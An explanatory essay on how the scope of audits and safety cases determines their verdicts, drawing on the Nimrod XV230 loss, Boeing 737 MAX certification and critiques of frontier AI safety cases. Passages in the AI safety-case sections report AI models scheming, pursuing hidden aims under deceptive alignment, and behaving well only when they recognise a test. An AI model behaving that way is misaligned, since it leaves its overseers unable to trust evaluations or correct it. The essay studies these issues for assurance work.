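# How audit scope shapes the conclusions of AI safety assurance

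## What an audit's scope is and how it can settle the verdict

An audit's scope is which system and which harms the auditor undertakes to cover, under what conditions, over what period, against which requirements and with what evidence. Passengers, investors and users of AI models can seldom check for themselves that an aircraft, a set of accounts or a model is what its maker says it is, so they rely on an assessor. No assessor examines everything, so somebody sets the scope before the work starts. An assessor can do faultless work within that scope and still leave readers with a false belief because the problem is outside it.

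The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reissued its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* in May 2026. The standard defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets a set of requirements, the audit criteria. The auditor may work for the organisation being audited, for a customer, or for an outside body such as a certifier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly. Under its definition, an audit of a leading AI developer needs an outside assessor with deep access to information that the company does not publish.

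A safety case is an argument, usually written by the people who build or run the system. European regulators turned to safety cases after accidents such as the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster. Kelly (2003) writes in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* that standards existed before those accidents, but designers and operators had failed to show that they had thought about safety systematically. A safety case has a claim, an argument, evidence and a stated context. In one of Kelly's examples, about the control system of an industrial press, the claim is that the control logic has no faults. The argument divides this into two claims, that the system meets all its safety requirements and that the software is free of every hazard the engineers identified. The argument therefore leaves out any hazard they didn't identify. The evidence includes fault trees (diagrams of the combinations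 of failures that could cause an accident) and the results of tests for particular hazards. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry includes context in its definition, which requires a case that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

Electropedia, an online vocabulary of technical terms, defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. The maker, a customer or an outside party may carry it out, according to BSI, the British standards body. It matters most where the law requires a maker to complete it before putting the product on the market.

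### The parts of a scope

The *trigger* is the rule that determines whether anyone has to make an assessment. Brundage and colleagues confine their proposal to general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the state of the art. Under a rule like that, a model thirteen months behind would get no verdict, even if auditors made no mistakes.

An audit's scope also includes the *object and its version*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write its product code. The safety case applies only to that configuration. If the company moves to a later version of Gemini, the agent may not merge code until engineers revalidate it.

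The *system boundary* separates what the assessor examines from the environment, which the assessor assumes will behave as expected. Barrett and colleagues ask for an explicit statement of what lies inside the boundary, what counts as environment and what is out of scope. RobotCorp puts the configured agent inside, along with its permissions, the monitoring of the code it writes and the robot features that limit the damage if harmful code gets through. RobotCorp also depends on the base model as Google supplies it, the internet and its own corporate functions, but it places these outside the boundary and does not vouch for them.

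An audit's scope also includes a choice of *harms*. Brundage and colleagues name four groups: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, breaches of information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on AI. They leave out slower changes to society, such as the loss of skills among people who rely on AI for analysis. The choice of *conditions and adversaries* is separate, because a harm that is unlikely in ordinary use may be likely under attack. Kelly gives sabotage as an example of something a safety case may exclude, provided that the exclusion is written down.

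The *period* may be a past year of accounts or a stretch of future use; RobotCorp's claim covers three months. The *criteria* are the requirements and the pass mark. They include financial auditors' materiality threshold, the size above which they judge that an error would sway readers. *Access* means the models, documents, staff and data that an outside assessor is allowed to see. Access limits all the rest, because an auditor can't cover internal tools that the company withholds, even if the contract lists them.

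Much of this was already in Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, one of the papers that brought the safety case over from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They defined scope as the range of conditions under which the safety case holds, and they asked developers to set out three things:

- a detailed specification of the system and of how people will reach it, for example through an online interface or by downloading the model itself;
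- the changes that the case can absorb and those that call for a new one;
- any other restriction, such as an expiry date, an assumption that a safeguard resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get round it), or an excluded use such as medical diagnosis.

They treated the safety objectives, which serve as criteria, as a separate component. Their definition leaves out the trigger and the assessor's access, and both become important once someone other than the developer does the checking.

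### Choosing the scope and applying the test

Once someone has fixed all these parts, the remaining work is largely mechanical. The auditor runs the prompts, counts the failures and compares the count with the limit. ISO's principles are meant to enable auditors who work independently of one another to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. Auditors still exercise judgement when they pick a sample or decide what counts as a failure, but a second auditor can repeat the work, and everyone can see if the two disagree.

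Two competent auditors who examine different halves of the same company may reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. Repeating an auditor's test doesn't check the choice of scope, because the second auditor leaves out whatever the first did. That choice depends on the assessment's purpose, its budget and who has the power to set its terms, which may well be the party being audited. ISO notes that in an internal audit, the client who requests the audit can also be the auditee. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information.

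### Two invented examples

Suppose an AI company runs its models in four ways, each with a different chance of a serious incident in a given year: 0.1% for the public chat product, 0.2% for the API (the interface other firms' software uses to call the model), 3% for coding agents the company uses internally, and 0.7% for versions adapted to particular customers. Suppose also that incidents in different uses are independent, and that the limit is a 1% chance of at least one serious incident a year.

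An auditor who covers the chat product and the API multiplies the chances that each gets through the year safely and subtracts the result from one. This gives 1 − (0.999 × 0.998), or about 0.3%, so the company passes. An auditor who covers all four uses gets 1 − (0.999 × 0.998 × 0.97 × 0.993), or about 4%, and the company fails by a wide margin. Both auditors have the same figures and limit, and neither made an arithmetic error.

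| Uses inside the scope | Yearly chance of a serious incident | Verdict at a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat and API | 0.3% | Pass |
| Public chat, API and customer versions | 0.998% | Pass |
| Internal coding agents alone | 3% | Fail |
| All four | 4% | Fail |

The verdict here depends on which uses the audit covers more than on how many. An auditor can cover three of the four uses and still pass the company, though only narrowly. Of the fifteen possible scopes that include at least one use, the eight with the coding agents all end in a fail, and the seven without them all end in a pass. Whoever decides whether internal deployment (the company's use of its own models) is in scope therefore decides the verdict.

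Because the limit applies to a total, including another use can only raise the figure. So if part of the company fails the audit, the whole company must fail too, but a pass for one part is only weak evidence that the whole would pass.

A wider scope does not always make an audit harder to pass. In a second invented case, a model gives a harmful answer to 20 of 1,000 hard prompts, a failure rate of 2%. The assessor then adds 9,000 easy prompts, and the model fails 10 of them, which brings the overall rate down to 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%. If the pass mark is 1%, the model fails the first test and passes the wider one, although it still fails the same 20 hard prompts and 10 others besides. At the same failure rate on easy prompts, adding a little over 1,100 of them would be enough to bring the overall rate below 1%.

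The two cases differ because another source of risk adds to a total, whereas another batch of easy material dilutes an average. Neither a narrow scope nor a wide one is therefore stricter in itself, and a reader who knows only that an audit was "comprehensive" can't tell whether it was demanding. The 0.3% in the second case is accurate, and it may be just what a firm needs if its staff will ask mostly easy questions, but it is the wrong number for someone worried about attackers, who will look for the hard prompts.

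### Scoped claims and headline claims

The auditor of the chat product and the API has established a scoped claim, a conclusion with all its limits attached: for those two uses, in that year, the chance of a serious incident was about 0.3%. Readers are likely to take away a headline claim, "the company passed its safety audit". The scoped claim is true, but the headline claim suggests something about the coding agents that nobody has checked.

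In a more realistic example from Brundage and colleagues, an auditor working at the lowest of their four levels of assurance might conclude that a three-week evaluation through an API found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They add that an audit at this level cannot detect abilities that take sophisticated prompting to bring out, systems the company has not disclosed, or deliberate concealment. Shortening the conclusion to "no cyber risk found" omits both the conditions of the evaluation and these limits. They use the term "abstraction error" for the general mistake of treating a part as if it were enough to judge the whole, and they describe four kinds.

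A scoped claim can also mislead when it is applied in a new setting. In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argued that scheming by its model, meaning covertly working against the people who run it, could not lead to severe harm in any of Google's internal deployments. Barrett and colleagues tried to reuse that case for RobotCorp and ran into three obstacles. Google's argument relied on its internal oversight, which customers don't get when they buy the model. Severe harm, as interpreted in an earlier review, meant more than $1 billion in damage, far more than most customers could accept. Google DeepMind and the reviewers had also raised objections to the argument that nobody had resolved. The first two obstacles are matters of scope and would block the transfer even if Google's argument were perfect, while the unresolved objections weaken the argument even for Google's own deployments.

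### The case for limits

Even so, a limited scope is not a fault, because limits make a claim definite enough to be wrong. "Context-free safety is impossible to argue," Kelly writes, and he invites the reader to try it for an ordinary house-brick. A brick is safe in a wall and dangerous when someone throws it, so no amount of testing would establish that it is safe in every context. An unlimited claim about an AI model has the same problem. Suppose an auditor signed a statement that a model "is safe" and gave no version, use or date. If a user then jailbroke next year's version and did some harm with it, the auditor could reply that the statement never meant that version, critics could insist that it did, and nothing in the text would settle the dispute.

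Cost also limits an audit's scope. ISO notes that auditors work from samples because they have limited time and resources. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their lowest level of assurance costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 for an engagement of a few weeks to a few months, and that their most demanding levels cost several million dollars a year, though they stress that these figures are very uncertain. Even with unlimited money, an audit of general-purpose AI could not be complete, because people use such systems for open-ended purposes. Buhl and colleagues judged it virtually impossible to go through every risk scenario one by one, and expected that developers might have to write safety cases for particular applications instead of for general release. They still saw a reason to widen scopes as methods improved, since developers and the public both gain when someone can vouch for more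 uses.

Brundage and colleagues, however, warn that a narrow scope can let a company technically keep its commitments while critical risks go unexamined. They would allow exclusions, but they say an audit report should list the risks and kinds of information the auditor left out and give the reason for each, whether a shortage of resources, irrelevance or the company's refusal of access. A buyer can accept an exclusion that follows from the product's purpose, but one that follows from a refusal is itself evidence for the buyer to consider.

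### Scope failure and execution failure

An assessment can mislead people because its boundary was in the wrong place, but often the cause is the assessor's poor work. To help tell the two apart, for an aircraft or an AI model, one can move the boundary while keeping the criteria and the standard of evidence fixed. If the verdict changes, the problem is a scope failure, and if it stays the same and is still wrong, the problem is an execution failure.

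The audit of the company with four uses is a scope failure, because work of the same quality would have turned the pass into a fail if it had also covered the coding agents. Suppose another company has only a chat product and an API. The true yearly risk from the API is 2%, but the auditor, who had a full year of logs, read only one quiet week and recorded 0.2%. The correct total is about 2.1%, well over the limit. This is an execution failure, because the audit already covered both products and an equally careless look at a wider area would not have helped.

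The test holds the criteria fixed, even though they are part of the scope, because if they could vary, a low enough pass mark would reverse any fail, and every wrong verdict would count as a scope failure. If a company refuses to hand over its logs, it has in effect changed the audit's boundary, so leaving them out is a matter of scope. It is a matter of execution if the auditor receives the logs but doesn't read them.

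The test has two weaknesses. First, some boundary would overturn almost any verdict, so the comparison has to be with a boundary that someone could sensibly have drawn at the time, given how readers were going to use the verdict. Second, the test depends on what equally good work would have found where nobody looked. Investigators can often establish this after a crash or a bankruptcy, but if nothing has gone wrong yet, the answer may be a guess. The finding should then be that the boundary left the question open. An assessor can also fail in both ways, by drawing the boundary in the wrong place and working carelessly inside it.

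## The Nimrod aircraft safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded after refuelling in flight during a mission over Helmand province in Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. Nobody had fired on the aircraft. The year before, the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. Hazard H73 in that safety case was a fire started by the hot pipe that set XV230 alight, and the MOD had rated it "Tolerable".

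Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss.

The heat came from the cross-feed duct, which carried air at about 400 degrees through the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment low in the fuselage. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. In about 1979 British Aerospace added an air-conditioning unit that used the same hot air, and in about 1989 it added permanent equipment for in-flight refuelling. The fuel probably came from a valve further forward, which lets fuel out when a tank overfills. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the fuel likely ran back along the outside of the aircraft and came in again through joints and seals. Haddon-Cave thought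 a leaking fuel coupling was the next most likely source. Most of the wreckage disappeared after the crash, so investigators could only judge which source was more probable. If the fuel did overflow, the valve and the duct were both working as designed, so an engineer looking for broken parts would have found none.

### From the hazard list to the signature

BAE Systems, the successor to the firms that built the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The MOD's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

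BAE Systems was supposed to identify and assess the hazards. At the end of its two phases it had left 40% of them "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. Some hazards, including H73, were in both groups, so the two groups together made up less than 70% of the total. Haddon-Cave found that at the handover meetings in 2004 BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified.

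Neither of the other two organisations caught this. The MOD team had given the project to a relatively junior person and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

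The MOD team then "sentenced" the outstanding hazards, meaning it decided how serious each risk was and whether the fleet could fly with it. Such a rating combines an event's severity with its likelihood. A fire in the bay could destroy the aircraft, so the rating of H73 depended on likelihood. According to Army Technology, the team's leader said after the crash that they had graded an explosion in the dry bay "improbable", and that it should have had a higher grade, which would have warranted further action.

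Several of the facts that bore on the likelihood and consequences of a fire were wrong. The Military Aviation Authority sets out the main errors:

| Entry in the safety case | The real aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| Crews used the cross-feed duct only to start the engines | Crews routinely used it throughout flight |
| Insulation kept the outside of the hot ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
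| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

At one leak per million flying hours, a leak every fortnight would require 26 million flying hours a year, or nearly 3,000 aircraft flying continuously. The gap is smaller if the engineers meant the rate per coupling, not per aircraft, but the Military Aviation Authority still judges the estimate far too optimistic.

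Haddon-Cave attributed much of the carelessness to a belief in all three organisations that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who hold that belief will see a safety case as a record of something they already know. *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* (Human Factors 101) describes the result as a documentary exercise when an analytical one was needed.

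Thirty years of flying is evidence, but the aircraft and its use had changed during that time. When BAE Systems began work, the permanent refuelling equipment had been in place for only about twelve years, and the RAF had started to use the fleet much more heavily in the late 1990s. The record also contained warnings, including fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that had alarmed nobody. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave said the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

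### Which faults came from the boundary

The fatal hazard, H73, was already inside the boundary, so the boundary test fairly clearly identifies a failure of execution rather than scope. Haddon-Cave wrote that with "proper skill, care and attention" the team would have found and dealt with the fire risk. His counterfactual changes the quality of the work, not its scope. With a wider boundary, the same team would probably have listed more hazards and left a similar share open. The unread reports and the nonexistent fire suppression system were also execution failures. Anyone who inspected the bay or its drawings could have found that the system wasn't there.

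The choice of evidence is harder to classify. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, took part in the safety case, and very few people there knew that it existed. Aircrew could have told BAE Systems that the duct was hot throughout flight, and maintainers could have told it how often couplings leaked. The Military Aviation Authority concludes that input from operators would have caught the mistake about the duct. Equally able engineers who asked more people would therefore have had better figures for the likelihood of a fire. This makes the choice of evidence a boundary fault, but it may not have changed the verdict, because the MOD team might have ignored the better figures as it ignored much of what it already had.

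The regulations of September 2002 required a safety case to identify, assess and mitigate hazards before they caused an accident. Only an aircraft in service can have an accident, so the Nimrod's worn insulation was within the scope of BAE Systems' work, and the engineers described it wrongly. This error differs from a common failing that Haddon-Cave lists in safety cases for old military equipment, which is to assess the equipment as it exists on paper instead of the ageing equipment in service.

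The overflow valve looks more like a boundary problem, because it was just forward of the bay. An engineer who considered only what was inside the bay would have seen a hot pipe and missed the fuel coming in from outside. Moving the boundary to include the valve would have put the fuel and the heat in the same assessment. But the whole aircraft was in scope, and crews had already seen fuel leave this valve during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further aft, so a careful team would have considered the valve wherever the boundary was. If the fuel came from a coupling inside the bay instead, the boundary's position made no difference.

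The Nimrod case is therefore mainly an execution failure. The exclusion of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft made it worse.

### The dispute over safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. If she is right, the problems with the Nimrod safety case began with the assignment, before anyone did the work badly. An engineer asked to argue that an aircraft is safe can cite a fire suppression system as evidence and has little reason to check that it exists.

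Haddon-Cave describes many military safety cases as "self-fulfilling prophesies" whose writers argue that equipment is safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. He says they tend to give customers the answer they want. Even so, he calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended that the MOD keep them, write them in-house with a major role for operators and maintainers, and rename them "Risk Cases". He also adopted advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York that the writer of a safety case should argue that the risks are controlled and say where remedial work is still needed. This lets the writer report an unresolved hazard without having to claim that the aircraft is safe.

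Kelly had conceded many of the faults in print before Haddon-Cave reported. In a 2008 article that Haddon-Cave recommends, he warned against claiming that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and then simply pointing the reader to the hazard log. He also warned that an industry needs people who can find the flaws in a safety case as well as people who can write one, and that it often has too few who can find the flaws. Their scrutiny shows whether a case is strong or weak. This approach also answers Leveson, since it allows for the writer's bias and relies on someone else to correct it.

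Nimrod did have an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which was outside both BAE Systems and the MOD. But QinetiQ never clarified its role, and the MOD failed to appoint a safety adviser to audit the case properly. QinetiQ therefore signed off the safety case without giving the MOD an independent assessment of it.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a method called Assurance 2.0 to make the challenge part of the safety case. Its writers must search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong, and address them explicitly. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the method to an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the ability to help attackers. They want challengers from inside and outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws, and they offer a checklist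 of defeaters for this type of argument. They would prioritise defeaters by how likely each is to hold up, how much it would damage the argument's logic and confidence in the conclusion, and how much effort it would take to resolve.

They also calculated how confident a developer would have to be in each part of an argument. Suppose that the main claim holds only if seven independent components all hold. To have 95% confidence in the claim, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If the developer is only 95% sure of each component, confidence in the claim falls to 0.95⁷, or about 70%. The seven components were only a fragment of a full safety case, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues expect that such high confidence would be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future. They add that the figures might improve if several different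 lines of argument supported the same claim.

The calculation helps correct the tendency to approve a long argument because each step looks plausible, but it covers only the claims that somebody wrote down. If nobody had thought of fuel entering the dry bay from outside, the percentages attached to the existing claims would not have allowed for it. A challenger might have thought of it, particularly one who had spoken to the crews.

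Nimrod therefore supports Leveson's diagnosis more than it supports abandoning safety cases. The belief that the aircraft was safe distorted the work, but the same three organisations could have filled in a hazard analysis just as carelessly. The defenders' remedy is plausible, but it depends on challengers having the time and skill to read the case, and on their employer letting them say it is bad.

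### Fallacies in real safety arguments

Before *The Nimrod Review* appeared, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues assessed the quality of the reasoning in safety arguments in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. They found eight publicly available arguments and chose three that a reader without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers read each argument separately, noted any reasoning that seemed faulty, and then agreed on a combined list.

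They counted 29 fallacies in a case for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace, 14 in a preliminary case for running that airspace as a single system, and two in a Swiss case for storing radioactive waste in a clay formation. Most of the fallacies in the case on vertical distance were reasons irrelevant to the claim. For instance, its writers gave four premises to show that the design of flight crew training was valid, but three of them established only that somebody had specified parts of the training.

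The single-airspace case contained the kind of error that matters most for scope. Its writers argued that the whole airspace would be safe because each region would be, but they did not consider what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next. Both reviewers marked this as a fallacy of composition. The Nimrod's overflow valve posed a similar problem on a smaller scale, since two areas that look acceptable separately may be dangerous together. In the Swiss case, a panel of experts chose which scenarios to analyse. Greenwell and colleagues objected that the writers should have listed some of the rejected scenarios, with reasons, because otherwise a reader cannot judge the selection.

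The counts are imprecise. Both reviewers had independently found only eight of the 45 fallacies on the final lists. Some of that disagreement comes from how they counted. One inference recurred 15 times in the case on vertical distance, and one reviewer flagged every instance while the other stopped after the first few. But they also disagreed about which passages were ambiguous, and each flagged two that the other had not. The sample is small, and in two of the three cases the reviewers read only the parts presented as diagrams. The study shows that bad reasoning gets into serious safety cases, but it gives little idea of how often.

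The researchers compiled a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to look for, drawn from these cases and from logic textbooks. They left out deliberate deception, on the assumption that safety arguments don't contain it, and wishful thinking, because people are unlikely to write it down. Haddon-Cave later found a deliberate failure to disclose at the Nimrod handover, and an unwritten belief behind the whole project that was close to wishful thinking. A reviewer of the logic would also have accepted the argument about the fire suppression system, which didn't exist, because the inference from such a system to a lower risk is sound.

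Yuan, Manandhar, Kelly and colleagues later began *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2016) with the complaint that reviewing arguments by hand takes expensive expertise. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) reports clear examples of good work across industry, but many more where organisations do not use safety cases effectively.

### The charge against AI safety cases

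*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers adopted the safety case without most of its method. All three authors work at the University of York, as Kelly and McDermid did. The paper says that people who propose safety cases for AI justify them by their record in other industries. That justification works only if AI developers also adopt the techniques those industries use. Developers who don't should call their work evidence presented at release.

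Feakins and colleagues mainly object to the timing of AI safety cases. In the established method, engineers begin a safety case when they begin to develop the system and keep it up to date until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and a test flight without a crash is only one part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases are mostly about whether a finished model shows dangerous behaviour shortly before release. One of the founding papers, by Clymer and colleagues, explicitly concentrates on deployment decisions. The Nimrod safety case is an extreme example of the danger of starting late, because its writers began some 30 years after the aircraft was designed and had strong reasons to defend the existing design.

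Another complaint is that one published template for cyber risk rests the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, without explaining why the evidence supports it. Feakins and colleagues also question which harms count. Clymer and colleagues define catastrophe as "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Feakins and colleagues ask whether giving a model the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches the billions, and who decides. A developer who sets the threshold there can leave smaller harms out of the safety case, however good the tests are.

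They work through two hazards to show what they would do instead. One is that a model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They trace this ability to the model's initial training data, and judge that developers cannot remove it completely because there is too much data. The developer therefore reduces the risk by training the model on human ratings of its answers. This is imperfect, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Training on human ratings can also make a model more likely to flatter users, and a named risk owner has to decide whether to accept that side effect.

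The other hazard is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used deliberative alignment to cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. For both hazards, they draw a diagram linking the top claim, that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, to controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each.

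The weapons example shows the advantage of starting early, because the developer must then consider the training data and record who accepted what. The deception example is less convincing. A model that conceals its aims may behave well whenever it recognises a test, so a low rate of scheming in tests is weaker evidence than a low rate of cracks in a turbine blade. The diagram also covers only identified hazards, in this case two, and its top claim is still limited to catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues move the safety case earlier in the system's life, but their example leaves the choice of harms largely unchanged.

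People who write AI safety cases have already answered part of this criticism. Clymer and colleagues note that their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. Buhl and colleagues provide for later changes to the system, so they do not treat a case as finished at release. In a list of open problems, Hilton and colleagues discuss steps during development, including a separate safety case for the first stage of training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this work but consider it limited, and they object that separate cases for each stage divide something an assessor should judge as a whole. The airspace study partly supports that objection, because an assessor who approves each stage may miss what carries over from one stage to the next.

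Feakins and colleagues are less convincing when they respond to Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case. They reply that the MOD considered risk cases and rejected them, but Haddon-Cave had proposed a single document, under a new name, to replace the safety case. The rejection of that proposal is little evidence about the value of a second document in which a different writer argues that the system is dangerous. Such a document would directly address Leveson's worry about bias, provided that its writer had enough access to the system to find out what the developer had left out.

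## The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing and its regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), largely followed the certification rules for the 737 MAX, but those rules did not require anyone to examine the combination of faults behind two crashes. The engineers who assessed the Nimrod, by contrast, had listed the fatal hazard but described it wrongly. The FAA certified the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

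On both flights, a false sensor reading set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The sensor measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. The MAX's engines differed in size and position from those of earlier 737s. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added MCAS because of this difference, so that the new aircraft would handle like the old ones. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it.

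Much of what follows comes from *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The FAA asked the panel to review only the flight control system, and the panel lacked the expertise to judge maintenance training.

### Reviewing only what had changed

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. The FAA issued the 737's in 1967, and in 2012 Boeing applied to add the MAX to that certificate as the 12th derivative. Under the changed product rule, the maker of a derivative must show that the changed parts, and any areas the change affects, meet the safety requirements. A maker that alters a door, for example, doesn't have to prove the whole aircraft again. The maker may also meet older versions of some requirements, for instance where meeting the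 newest would be impractical or add little safety. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) judged the rule effective for separate changes. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction when someone modifies an AI system.

MCAS relied on angle-of-attack sensors that Boeing had carried over from the previous 737. Because MCAS did not affect the sensors, they fell outside the review, even though a false reading from one of them could now make MCAS move the tail. The JATR recommended that reviewers also look at "areas affecting a change".

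JATR found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rules when they decided that the MAX did not need a new type certificate. The guidance dealt with large structural changes and did not treat new software, or a new role for the crew, as substantial. While deciding how much training 737 pilots would need for the MAX, the FAA once raised the concern that many small changes might add up, and asked for their cumulative effects to be considered. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for this and that the guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted Boeing's answer in January 2016.

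Boeing also influenced which features looked new. At an internal meeting in 2013, its staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact", according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The Boeing team planned to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. Boeing later told the committee that the team had simply decided to keep the name MCAS. The report concedes that describing MCAS as an addition was technically accurate and that Boeing called it new in some of the material it gave the FAA.

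The FAA and an applicant settle difficult points in "issue papers", but none of the MAX's 88 was specifically about MCAS. JATR believed that an issue paper on MCAS would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots move with the control column.

### One function in several documents

Boeing described MCAS mostly in revisions of documents written for the previous 737. These descriptions were split between two certification plans, one for the stabiliser and one for the autopilot and related systems. Nobody assessed the safety of MCAS as a complete function, from sensor to tail. Disconnected groups within the FAA each received part of the information, and JATR concluded that this made the implications hard to recognise.

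The FAA had also handed much of the checking to Boeing. US law allows it to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, and most aviation authorities do something similar, because manufacturers have the expertise. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It had kept two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, two months before it certified the aircraft.

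JATR did not object to delegation, provided that the regulator stays involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently, and there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA. JATR believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, which is plausible, though it is a judgement made in hindsight. Delegation left fewer independent people in a position to notice that the review had left out the sensor, though it did not cause that omission.

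### How the rating depended on the pilots

Early in a design, engineers rate how serious the effects would be if each function failed. The rating determines how rare the failure must be. The definitions below follow KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's report on the Lion Air crash. The probability limits are the usual ones for this four-class scale.

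| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to do their tasks accurately or completely | 1 in 10 million |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or increase in workload | 1 in 100,000 |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or increase in workload | 1 in 1,000 |

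KNKT itself gives 1 in 10 million for Major, but it takes that figure from an older FAA scale that had no Hazardous class.

The difference between Major and Hazardous is largely a judgement about whether the crew can cope. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS command in normal flight as Major. It assumed pilots would notice the nose drop, pull back on the column and use the electric trim switches to return the stabiliser to its proper position. It allowed them four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome.

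The four-second response time came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. JATR found no studies to support the figure, and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event. Boeing's simulator tests in 2012 also made the fault easier to recognise, because its engineers moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate a false sensor reading. The pilots therefore did not have to deal with the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, or with the airspeed and altitude warnings that appeared on the Lion Air flight. Boeing said it was testing how pilots responded to the stabiliser's movement, whatever the cause.

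In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the outcome "catastrophic". According to the House committee, Boeing cited this result repeatedly in internal documents but never gave it to the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to. One slow response can't establish how often airline pilots would respond slowly, but it did indicate that the rating should be "catastrophic" if they did.

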